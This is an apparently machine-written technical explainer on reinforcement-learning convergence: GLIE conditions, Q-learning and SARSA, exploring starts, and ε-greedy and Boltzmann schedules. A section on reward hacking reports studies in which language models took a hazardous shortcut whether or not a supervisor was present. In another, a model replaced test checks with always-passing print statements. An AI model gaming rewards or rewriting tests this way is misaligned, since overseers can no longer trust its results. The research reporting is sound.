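# Infinite exploration in reinforcement learning: the GLIE conditions and the actions an agent never tries

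## What the learner estimates and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward. To find them, it must sometimes try actions that do not currently look best, which researchers call exploration. The classic proofs that such an agent ends up acting optimally assume that it tries every action in every situation infinitely often. For agents that evaluate their own behaviour, the proofs also assume that exploration fades away. Together, the two conditions are called GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration".

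No real agent runs forever, and many never try some of the actions open to them. Anyone who builds or inspects an agent therefore needs to know how much of the convergence guarantee still holds. AI safety researchers have a further reason to ask, because one of the untried actions may let the agent tamper with its own reward.

### States, actions and rewards

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the basic quantities on a one-dimensional grid with three cells. A version of this example has a robot in a corridor. The states are the cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, and in each state the robot has two actions, left and right. Each attempt, called an episode, starts in cell 1. Moving right from cell 3 takes the robot to a charger, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving left from cell 1 takes it through a door, which ends the episode with no reward. Every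 other move gives a reward of 0.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the expected reward $R(s,a)$ for taking that action. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the corridor, all the probabilities are 0 or 1. A robot with slipping wheels would have some probabilities in between.

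A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. We compare policies by adding up the rewards they bring, after multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so every action except right in cell 3 has value 0. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, left and right in cell 2 would have the same value, because the robot can still reach the charger either way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route is the best one.

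### The Q-value and the table of estimates

The Q-value of a state-action pair (one action taken in one state) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking that action in that state. It depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the agent behaves optimally from then on, the result is the optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q^*(s',b)$$

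In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. There is one such equation for each state-action pair, and together they have exactly one solution. In the corridor, one can solve them by working back from the charger. Right in cell 3 is worth 1, so right in cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and right in cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Left in cell 3 leads to cell 2, where the best action is worth 0.9, so it is also worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

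The robot cannot do this calculation, because it knows neither $P$ nor $R$. Instead it keeps a table with one estimate for each state-action pair and corrects an entry whenever it tries that pair. A learner of this kind is a tabular learner: what it learns about one pair changes no other entry directly. (A neural network is different, since adjusting it for one situation usually shifts its estimates for others.)

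Suppose that all six entries start at 0 and that the robot overwrites an entry with each new result. In the first episode it goes right, left, right, right, right. Only the last move earns a reward, so only the entry for right in cell 3 changes, to 1. In the second episode it goes straight to the charger. The best entry in cell 3 is now 1, so the entry for right in cell 2 becomes 0.9. In the third episode it goes straight there again, and the entry for right in cell 1 becomes 0.81, so the effect of the reward has spread back by one cell per episode.

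| State-action pair | Optimal value $Q^*$ | Estimate after three episodes | Times tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1, right | 0.81 | 0.81 | 4 |
| Cell 2, left | 0.729 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2, right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Cell 3, left | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3, right | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The robot has never gone left in cell 3, and the table's entry for that action is badly wrong. It went left in cell 2 once, before it had found any reward, and that entry is wrong too. The entry for left in cell 1 is correct, but only because its starting value happens to equal the true value. If the door led to a second charger worth 10, the table would be the same.

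### Q-learning and SARSA

The best-known rules for correcting the table are Q-learning and SARSA. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, lands in state $s'$ and there chooses its next action $a'$. The two rules then read:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\bigr)$$

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

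The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new result. (The overwriting robot had $\alpha = 1$.) The rules differ only in the term that follows $\gamma$. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent does there. SARSA uses the estimate for the action the agent chooses there, and is named after the five items its update needs: $s, a, r, s', a'$.

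Suppose the table above holds the current estimates, and the robot moves right from cell 2 to cell 3 and then happens to go left. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Q-learning uses the 1 for going right in cell 3 and leaves the entry for going right in cell 2 at 0.9. SARSA uses the 0 for going left in cell 3 and reduces that entry to 0.45.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, split a learning algorithm into an update rule, which changes the estimates, and a learning policy, which picks the actions while the agent is still learning. The simplest learning policy is greedy, which means it always takes the action with the highest current estimate. An ε-greedy policy takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action 95% of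 the time and the other action 5% of the time, because half of the random picks land on the greedy action. These percentages don't depend on how far apart the estimates are. In Murphy's example, estimates of 1 and 9 lead to the same 5% and 95% as estimates of 4.9 and 5.1.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns the value of greedy behaviour even if the agent behaves differently. SARSA is on-policy, so it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including random moves. The two rules are the same when the learning policy is purely greedy, but then the robot may never find out what is behind the door.

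If the robot keeps ε at 0.1 forever, the SARSA estimate for right in cell 1 tends to about 0.792 instead of 0.81, because that is the move's value when the robot keeps exploring. Right is still the best action everywhere. In a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, however, exploration changes which action is best. For an agent that never explores, the two actions have values of 75.8 and 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, so the second action is better. This happens because the first action leads towards a state where a random move greatly reduces the return.

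### Converging with probability one

Both the environment and the learning policy may involve chance, so two runs of the same agent can differ. A convergence theorem therefore concerns all possible runs, each imagined as going on forever. The estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability one, or "almost surely", if the runs in which they fail to do so have a total probability of zero:

$$\Pr\Bigl(\lim_{t\to\infty} Q_t(s,a) = Q^*(s,a)\ \text{for every } s \text{ and } a\Bigr) = 1$$

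An unlucky robot with ε = 0.1 could still pick the greedy action on all $n$ visits to a cell, but the chance of this is $0.95^n$. That is about 0.6% for 100 visits, and it approaches zero as $n$ grows.

Convergence means that in almost every run, all the estimates eventually stay within any chosen distance of their targets, such as 0.01. The time this takes varies from run to run, and convergence alone puts no bound on it. An agent that has stopped training has completed only a finite part of a run, so convergence alone doesn't guarantee that its estimates are that close.

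*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves that Q-learning converges almost surely. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. It does not establish whether a particular agent meets the theorem's assumptions.

### Estimates, greedy policy and behaviour

Saying that an agent "converges to the optimum" can refer to its estimates, the greedy policy derived from them, or its actual behavior. These do not always converge together.

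Convergence of the estimates is enough to make the greedy policy optimal in the limit, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows for Q-learning. The corridor makes the reason easy to see. The closest contest between two actions is in cell 2, where right beats left by 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. Once every estimate is within 0.085 of the truth, no error can reverse the order, and the greedy action is the right one in every cell. (Where two actions tie exactly, the greedy choice may flip between them forever, at no cost.)

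An optimal greedy policy does not imply accurate estimates. After three episodes the robot's greedy policy is optimal, but two of its six estimates are far off. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent's estimates are correct for the actions it does not take. An observer who watches the robot drive to the charger a thousand times learns nothing about whether its estimate for left in cell 3 is correct.

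Q-learning's estimates can converge to $Q^*$ without the robot's behaviour becoming optimal. The robot can even choose every move by coin toss, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state. With ε fixed at 0.1 and a perfect table, it still goes the wrong way on 5% of its moves, and its expected return from cell 1 is about 0.752 instead of 0.81. Singh and colleagues point out that earlier theorems on Q-learning covered the estimates but gave no useful guidance on how to act during learning. They proved that under a GLIE learning policy the behaviour also becomes optimal. SARSA's estimates converge to $Q^*$ only if the agent's choices become optimal in the limit, because SARSA learns the value of the policy the agent is following.

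### Reward hacking and reward tampering

In the corridor, the designer wants the robot at the charger and rewards it for exactly that. Often the reward doesn't match what the designer wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The $r$ in both update rules is the observed reward, so the optimal Q-values are optimal for that number, whether or not it reflects the task.

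Reward hacking is getting high reward without doing the intended task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small text-based grid worlds and recorded both the observed reward and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In one grid, the short route runs through a hazardous area, and a supervisor is present only some of the time. The models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward but only 13.39 on the hidden score. In another grid, a boat race, the same model stepped on and off a single reward tile instead of completing laps. The boat race is a less clear case of reward hacking because the loop yielded little observed reward. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43, compared with 24.07 for a Qwen model that completed laps.

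Reward tampering is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent changes the process that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues use the term only for inappropriate influence on that process, not for gaming a badly chosen reward function. An agent that takes a hazardous shortcut is gaming the reward function, because the rules for awarding reward stay the same. In the coding experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the researchers deliberately gave a language model write access to the environment that tested its programs. The model tampered with its reward by replacing the checks in the test function with print statements that always pass, so wrong code scored as well as correct code.

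A learner can treat tampering with its reward like any other action. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a grid where the agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone, but some tiles switch the reward for an object between −1 and +1. An agent that steps on the tile for rocks can earn reward by collecting them. For a tabular learner, stepping onto that tile is one more state-action pair, with its own table entry and optimal Q-value.

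An agent's estimate of an action's value is not enough to tell whether any theorem guarantees that the agent has learned what the action is worth. An entry of 0 may belong to an action that the agent has tried a thousand times and found worthless, or to one it has never tried. Whether a guarantee applies depends on how the agent chose its actions, for how long, and whether it stored its estimates in a table. An agent may still learn without a guarantee. Singh and colleagues note that a greedy learning policy, with no deliberate exploration, produced the best backgammon program of its day.

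## What the convergence proof requires of each action

Three full proofs that Q-learning converges, published between 1992 and 1994, all assume infinite visitation, meaning that the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often. Watkins (1989) introduced the algorithm in *Learning from Delayed Rewards* with a sketch of a proof. Watkins and Dayan (1992) worked the proof out in full in *Q-Learning*, and they call infinite visitation the most important condition of their theorem. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) then gave a simpler proof in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, based on stochastic approximation, the theory of finding a quantity through many small corrections from noisy measurements. Their journal version appeared in 1994, the same year as a closely related proof by John Tsitsiklis.

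### Where infinite visits enter the proof

The later proofs rest on a lemma about errors that shrink under repeated correction. Write $x$ for a state-action pair and $\Delta_t(x) = Q_t(x) - Q^*(x)$ for the error in its table entry at time $t$. Subtracting $Q^*$ from both sides of the Q-learning rule gives

$$\Delta_{t+1}(x) = (1-\alpha_t(x))\,\Delta_t(x) + \alpha_t(x)\,F_t(x)$$

$$F_t(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_b Q_t(s',b) - Q^*(s,a)$$

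Here $F_t$ is the error in the new result, and the step size $\alpha_t(x)$ is zero for every pair except the one the agent has just tried. In the version of the lemma that Singh and colleagues use, the errors converge to zero with probability one under four conditions:

- There are finitely many pairs.
- Every step size lies between 0 and 1, and for each pair $\sum_t \alpha_t(x) = \infty$ while $\sum_t \alpha_t(x)^2 < \infty$.
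- The expected new error, given everything that has happened so far, is at most $\kappa$ times the largest current error in the table, for some fixed $\kappa < 1$. Mathematicians call this a contraction.
- The variance of $F_t$ is at most $K(1 + \max_x |\Delta_t(x)|)^2$ for some constant $K$.

(Singh and colleagues also allow an extra term in the contraction condition, as long as it fades to zero, because they need it for SARSA.)

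Q-learning meets the contraction condition because of discounting. The Bellman equation cancels the expected reward, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[F_t(s,a)] = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Bigl(\max_b Q_t(s',b) - \max_b Q^*(s',b)\Bigr)$$

Two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries, so the right-hand side is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table. In the corridor with an all-zero table, the largest error is 1, for going right in cell 3. The first update for going right in cell 2 has a target of 0, but the true value is 0.9, so the target is off by 0.9, which equals the bound.

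The step sizes for each pair must sum to infinity, which requires the agent to try the pair infinitely often. Since $\alpha_t(x)$ is zero whenever the agent does something else, only tries of the pair add to its sum, and each adds at most 1. If the agent tries a pair 50 times and never again, the sum is at most 50.

The step sizes must have an infinite sum so that an entry's arbitrary starting value loses its influence. After $n$ tries with step sizes $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, the weight remaining on the starting value is $(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_n)$. With step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, this weight is $1/(n+1)$ and tends to zero. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the step sizes have a finite sum and the weight tends to 1/2, so the starting value would still determine half of the entry even if the agent tried the action forever.

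Infinite visits are necessary for the step-size condition but do not guarantee it. A common step size that meets the condition is one over the number of times the agent has tried that state-action pair, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and the sum of the squares is finite, about 1.64. A step size of $1/t$, where $t$ counts the agent's steps across all pairs, can fail. If the agent tries some pair only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, that pair's step sizes add up to only about 1.64, even though the agent tries it infinitely often.

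### Why a fixed number of tries is not enough

In a task that consists of a single choice between two actions, discounting has no effect because nothing follows the choice. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so it is better, with an average reward of 2. The learner keeps the average reward it has received from each action.

After one try of each action, B's average is 0 with probability 0.8. A greedy learner then takes A and receives 1, as expected. Its estimate for A is already correct, so it keeps choosing A and its estimate for B never changes. If the designer makes it try B five times first, all five payments are 0 with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. The probability that B's average is below A's payment of 1 is still 0.07 after 20 tries and 0.02 after 50.

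Whether fifty tries are enough depends on the payments. Suppose B pays 1,000 with probability 0.002 instead. Its average payment is still 2, but the first 50 payments are now all 0 with probability 0.90. For any number of tries the designer fixes in advance, there is some environment where that number is too small. Watkins and Dayan point out more generally that, when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy without trying each action in each state infinitely many times.

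The same example shows why the squares of the step sizes need a finite sum. Suppose the learner uses a constant step size of 0.1 and its estimate for the original B is exactly right, at 2. Seven zeros in a row, which have probability 0.21, bring the estimate down to 0.96, below A's. If the learner keeps trying B, the estimate recovers, but it keeps rising and falling for as long as the learner runs, because a constant step size, unlike a shrinking one, never averages the noise away.

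Randomness is only one reason for repeated tries. Nothing in the corridor is random, yet the robot learned nothing when it tried left in cell 2 early on, because every entry in cell 1 was still 0. A pair's target depends on other entries, so the agent has to try the pair again after those entries have improved.

How long convergence takes depends heavily on the least-tried state-action pair. Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, studied a learner with a constant step size that draws each pair independently from a fixed distribution. The decay factor in their error analysis is $\rho = 1 - \alpha\, d_{\min}(1-\gamma)$ per update, where $d_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest pair. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a rarest pair that makes up 1% of the draws, $\rho$ is 0.9999, and the error takes about 6,900 updates to halve at that rate.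 If the rarest pair makes up 0.01% of the draws, halving takes about 690,000 updates. These figures come from a worst-case analysis, and many learners will do better, but a finite training run can still be too short to reduce the error much, even when every action has some chance of being tried.

### What happens to the entries that stop changing

If the agent never tries some state-action pairs, the rest of the table still converges, though possibly to values other than $Q^*$. The card game in Watkins and Dayan's proof illustrates this. The agent writes each experience (state, action, reward, next state) on a card and stacks the cards in order on top of a card that holds the table's starting values.

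To play an action, the player searches down the stack for a card with the same state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the step size used when the card was recorded. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and continues from its next state, using only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. If the search reaches the bottom card, the player receives the starting value for that pair and the game ends. Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q-learning table at any moment contains exactly the optimal values for this game. As the stack grows and every pair appears on more and more cards, the game comes to resemble the real environment.

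A pair that the agent has never tried appears on no card. Playing it leads straight to the bottom, so in the game it is an exit that pays its starting value. This suggests what the table converges to. Let $T$ be the set of pairs the agent tries infinitely often, and suppose it never tries the others. The limit $\tilde{Q}$ then satisfies

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b \tilde{Q}(s',b) \quad \text{for pairs in } T$$

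$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = Q_0(s,a) \quad \text{for all other pairs}$$

To confirm this with the lemma, we measure errors from $\tilde{Q}$ instead of $Q^*$. The frozen entries then have zero error, so the largest error in the table always belongs to a pair in $T$, and the contraction argument still holds with the same factor $\gamma$. The step-size conditions are needed only for pairs in $T$. If the agent tries a pair a few times and then stops for good, the same equations hold with the entry's last value in place of its starting value.

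In the corridor, suppose the robot tries everything forever except left in cell 3. The limits depend on the number with which that one entry started:

| State-action pair | True value $Q^*$ | Limit if left in cell 3 stays at 0 | Limit if left in cell 3 stays at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1, right | 0.81 | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| Cell 2, left | 0.729 | 0.729 | 3.645 |
| Cell 2, right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
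| Cell 3, left | 0.81 | 0 | 5 |
| Cell 3, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A starting value of 0 causes no errors in other entries, but a starting value of 5 makes three of them wrong, including those for pairs that the robot has tried millions of times. This happens because Q-learning uses the highest value in cell 3 even if the robot never takes the corresponding action.

For this to happen, something other than the estimates must keep the robot from going left in cell 3, such as a software block on the move. A greedy learner would not leave the action alone. Suppose that, in a state the learner keeps visiting, an untried action's frozen value were higher than the limit of every tried action. The tried entries would sooner or later all fall below it, and the learner would take the untried action. An action $u$ can therefore remain untried in such a state only if

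$$Q_0(s,u) \le \max_{a:\,(s,a)\in T} \tilde{Q}(s,a)$$

If an untried action's frozen value is below the highest value among the tried actions, it has no effect on the maximum. The entries for the tried actions then converge to the correct values for an environment without the untried action. For a greedy robot that never tries the door in cell 1, the door's entry stays at 0, below the 0.81 for going right. The robot would settle on 0.81 even if a charger worth 10 stood behind the door. This problem is the reason for starting the table with high values.

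### When an untried action costs nothing

Infinite visitation is the weakest condition that is sufficient in every environment, though an agent may behave optimally without it in a particular environment.

An untried action is harmless if both its true value and its frozen value are no higher than the value of the best action in that state, and the agent keeps trying that best action. The maximum in the state is then the true one, so $Q^*$ solves the equations above for all the other pairs. These equations have only one solution, so the other entries converge to their true values. The action "left" in cell 3 is an example if its entry stays at 0. Leaving a bad action untried may even help, since each try would have reduced the agent's reward.

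As with the door, the table alone cannot show whether an action can safely be left untried, so deciding this requires other information. A designer who knows that the only reward in the building is the 1 at the charger can work out that going left in cell 3 delays that reward by at least one step, so it is worth at most 0.9. Going right is worth 1, so the robot does not need to try going left there.

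State-action pairs that no policy can reach do not matter either. If the corridor had a fourth cell behind a solid wall, every action elsewhere would lead there with probability 0, so the entries for that cell would have no weight in the equation for any other entry. A guarantee that the whole table converges would not hold for this robot, but its behaviour could still be optimal from every cell it can be in. A room behind an unopened door can matter, because some policy reaches it.

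### Exploring starts

A simulator can start each episode in a randomly chosen state with a randomly chosen first action, a method called exploring starts. The agent then eventually tries every action in every state, even if it acts greedily after the first move. If the corridor's six state-action pairs are equally likely as starts, the chance that a given pair has not been a start in 50 episodes is about 0.01%. This is enough exploration for Q-learning, because Watkins and Dayan's theorem does not require each experience to begin where the previous one ended. However, somebody must be able to place the agent in any state, which is easy in a simulated corridor and often impossible outside a simulator.

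*Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) requires every state-action pair to have at least a fixed positive probability of starting each episode. A positive probability that shrinks over time may not be enough. In the paper's example, a pair starts episode $k$ with probability $1/(k+2)^2$, counting from $k = 0$, and with probability 1/2 it never starts any episode.

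Exploring starts are best known for their use with Monte Carlo learners, where infinite visits are not enough to guarantee convergence. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the episode ends, adds up the discounted rewards that followed an action, and moves the entry towards that total. It does not use its estimate for the next state. In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto list the convergence of Monte Carlo learning with exploring starts among the most fundamental open questions in the field.

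*Markov decision processes* (Delattre and Fournier, 2025) contains about the simplest environment in which learning can fail. It has one state and two actions, work and rest (names added here), which give rewards of 1 and 0 and lead back to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, working forever has a return of 10, and resting once before working forever has a return of 9. Suppose most episodes start with the action that is not currently greedy, and each episode updates only the entry for its first action.

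While rest is the greedy action, an episode that starts with work earns 1 and then nothing, so the estimate for work settles near 1. The occasional episode that starts with rest earns nothing and lowers the estimate for rest, until it drops below the estimate for work. Work then becomes the greedy action, but most episodes now start with rest and continue with work, for a total of 9, so the estimate for rest soon overtakes the estimate for work again. Both estimates can stay around 1 indefinitely while the greedy action keeps switching. Delattre and Fournier stress that the failure is "not due to a lack of exploration", since the learner updates both actions infinitely often. Q-learning would avoid this failure with the same starts, because its target for work is 1 plus 0.9 times the highest current estimate.

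The total in a Monte Carlo update depends on the current greedy policy, and a tiny change in the estimates can switch that policy and make the target jump. The contraction condition therefore fails, and a proof needs a different argument. In *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*, Tsitsiklis (2002) proved convergence when all pairs start episodes equally often. He repaired two gaps in the proofs in a 2020 erratum. He also showed that convergence holds for fixed but unequal starting probabilities if each episode updates only its starting pair, with a step size of one over the number of times that pair has started an episode.

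Later work added more safe cases. In *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts*, Liu (2020) treats problems without discounting. In *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, Wang and Ross (2020) proved convergence for problems where an optimal policy never visits the same state twice in an episode. These include the corridor, every other deterministic environment, and blackjack. Delattre and Fournier did not need this restriction, but their proof works only for $\gamma$ below 1/2. Oliviers and Vinnicombe showed that if an episode updates only its first pair, choosing the first action uniformly within each state is enough. The states can come up at very different rates, as long as none falls below the fixed minimum. This is a large practical gain in a game like chess, which has around $10^{45}$ positions but only tens of legal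 moves in each.

Other results from 2026 are negative. Chen (2026), in *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, studied a variant that stores one value per state and uses a single step-size sequence for all states. For a three-state example with update probabilities of 2%, 18% and 80%, Chen used computer-checked bounds to prove that the estimates have a positive probability of cycling forever through six policies, even though the learner updates every state infinitely often.

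Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, studied learners that average all the returns for each state-action pair. In their three-state example, each "move" pays 1 and each "stay" pays nothing. Moving forever is worth about 5.3, yet in 99.6% of runs from one initial table of estimates, all the estimates converged to about 1.6. This happened because the learner had updated "move" more often, so its step size for "move" was smaller. Whenever the estimates entered the region where moving was greedy everywhere, the larger corrections to "stay" pushed them out. Dividing a shared step size by the probability of choosing the first action in the starting state removes this imbalance, and Oliviers and Vinnicombe proved that the learner then converges to $Q^*$.

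The textbook version of the method also updates the pairs that the agent meets later in the episode. The evidence on this version comes from 40,000 simulated runs of a 13-state example, each a billion steps long. The later in training a run began, the less often it escaped from the wrong answer. A formula fitted to the results puts the share that escaped at roughly 19% for the earliest runs and 0.01% for the latest. Eight runs that began even later were still trapped after a trillion steps. This is strong evidence of failure, but not a proof. The example also depends on a rule that picks each episode's start according to the current estimates and steers the learner back whenever it begins to escape. If starts are instead drawn from one fixed distribution, the question remains open for the textbook version with $\gamma$ above 1/2 and states that can recur.

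## Choosing an exploration schedule that meets the GLIE conditions

Where nobody can place the agent in a state of their choice, the agent must get its tries from its own random moves. An exploration schedule sets how likely such moves are as learning goes on. If the probability falls too fast, some actions may stay untried forever, and if it never falls to zero, the agent never stops making random moves. Singh and colleagues call a learning policy GLIE if it has two properties:

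- Infinite exploration: the agent takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
- Greedy in the limit: with probability one, the learning policy becomes greedy with respect to the current estimates as time goes to infinity.

Infinite exploration is slightly weaker than infinite visitation because it doesn't apply to states the agent eventually stops visiting. The two are equivalent in a communicating environment, where the agent can reach every state from every other. SARSA's convergence theorem requires both GLIE properties, while Q-learning's requires only infinite exploration.

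### The extended Borel–Cantelli lemma

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent picks action $a$ on its $i$-th visit to state $s$, given everything that has happened before that choice. The lemma states that, with probability one,

$$\text{the agent picks } a \text{ on infinitely many visits} \iff \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} p_i = \infty$$

The reason is easiest to see when the designer fixes all the $p_i$ in advance. Their sum is then the expected number of tries, and if that is finite, the actual number is finite too in almost every run. If the sum is infinite, the probability that the agent never picks the action from visit $k$ onwards is

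$$\prod_{i \ge k} (1-p_i) \;\le\; \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i \ge k} p_i\Bigr) = 0$$

This holds for every $k$, so another try always follows. The ordinary Borel–Cantelli lemma needs independent choices for this second half, but a learner's choices are not independent, because each try changes the estimates and therefore the action probabilities on the next visit. Singh and colleagues use the extended version because it allows probabilities that depend on the history.

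Suppose that the agent picks some action with probability $1/n^2$ on visit $n$, starting from $n = 2$. The probability that it has still not tried the action after visit $N$ is

$$\prod_{n=2}^{N}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigr) = \prod_{n=2}^{N}\frac{(n-1)(n+1)}{n^2} = \frac{N+1}{2N}$$

which tends to exactly 1/2. In half of all runs the agent never tries the action, although it could have done so on any visit. With $1/n$ in place of $1/n^2$, the same product is $1/N$, which tends to zero.

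Summaries of GLIE often leave out how fast ε can fall. Murphy's example is an ε-greedy policy whose ε vanishes "gradually", and *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) counts ε-greedy as GLIE when ε goes to zero. Whether either description is correct depends on the rate.

### Schedules with a counter for each state

Singh and colleagues prove that ε-greedy exploration is GLIE with

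$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{n(s)}, \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the current state so far, including this one. With $m$ actions, each action has probability at least $c/(m\,n(s))$. The sum of these probabilities is infinite because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is, and ε itself goes to zero.

This schedule meets the conditions with almost no exploration. Suppose a state has 10 actions and $c = 0.9$. The expected number of random picks that land on a given action in $N$ visits is $0.09\,(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N)$, which is about 1.3 after a million visits. The probability that no random pick has landed on that action by then is about 27%. Because the sum grows like the logarithm of $N$, raising the expected number by one requires about 67,000 times as many visits, and reaching an expected ten random picks requires about $10^{48}$ visits.

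A slower decay is far more useful. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses $\varepsilon = c/\sqrt{n(s)}$, chosen so that the agent still explores enough when people sometimes interrupt it. This schedule is also GLIE without interruptions, and it gives about 180 expected tries of a given action in a million visits. The table compares several schedules for the same state, counting only random picks of that action.

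| Schedule for ε on visit $n$ | Expected tries in a million visits | Visits for ten expected tries | Infinite exploration | Greedy in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (constant) | 10,000 | 1,000 | yes | no |
| $0.9/\sqrt{n}$ | 180 | about 3,200 | yes | yes |
| $0.9/n$ | 1.3 | about $10^{48}$ | yes | yes |
| $0.9/n^2$ | 0.15 | never | no | yes |
| $0.9999^n$ | 1,000 | about 100 | no | yes |

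The exponential schedule in the last row fails the infinite-exploration condition, yet over a million visits an agent using it tries the action several hundred times as often as an agent using $0.9/n$. GLIE depends only on long-run behavior, so it is a poor guide to how much an agent explores in a finite run.

For the same reason, a designer can add as much early exploration as the task needs without losing the guarantee. One way is to let $c$ exceed 1 and cap ε at 1. With $\varepsilon = \min(1, 100/n(s))$, the agent acts at random on its first 100 visits to each state, and it can be expected to try a given action about 102 times in a million visits. The schedule is still GLIE, because a finite number of early visits cannot change whether the sum is infinite.

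A constant ε fails the greedy condition because the agent keeps taking each non-greedy action with probability $\varepsilon/m$. Many practical schedules end at a constant positive ε and fail for the same reason. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common one that lowers ε in equal steps over the planned episodes, for example from 0.95 to 0.05. If training continues at 0.05, the agent never becomes greedy.

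Keeping ε constant can be a sensible choice. Singh and colleagues note that an agent with persistent exploration keeps its ability to adapt, while one with decaying exploration gradually loses it. If the rewards change after a million visits, an agent on the $0.9/n$ schedule is unlikely to notice that a neglected action has improved. A constant ε also makes it easier to bound how long learning takes. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) studies a learner that picks actions uniformly at random at a fixed rate and otherwise uses a smoothed version of the greedy choice. Nanda and Chen proved that Q-learning brings the expected error below $\xi$ in a number of steps that grows roughly as $1/\xi^2$. Their proof needs the smoothing because a tiny change in the estimates can abruptly switch the greedy action under plain ε-greedy. They knew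 of no finite-time analysis for that case.

High reward in a finite run does not show that a schedule is GLIE. Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025), in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, quote both GLIE conditions and the infinite-sum requirement, and then test several schedules that fail it. Their learner used a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart. One schedule was $0.9999^t$, where $t$ counts iterations. Over all time it makes about 10,000 random picks, and the expected number after iteration 100,000 is only 0.45. Another falls in a straight line and reaches zero at iteration 25,000. Among the exponential schedules, $0.9999^t$ earned the most reward, so the failure did no visible harm on this task. (The tabular theorems would not have covered a neural network under any schedule.)

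### Boltzmann exploration

Unlike ε-greedy exploration, Boltzmann exploration takes the size of the estimates into account:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the agent increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. A GLIE schedule must therefore let $\beta$ grow to infinity, but slowly enough that the agent still tries the action with the lowest estimate infinitely many times.

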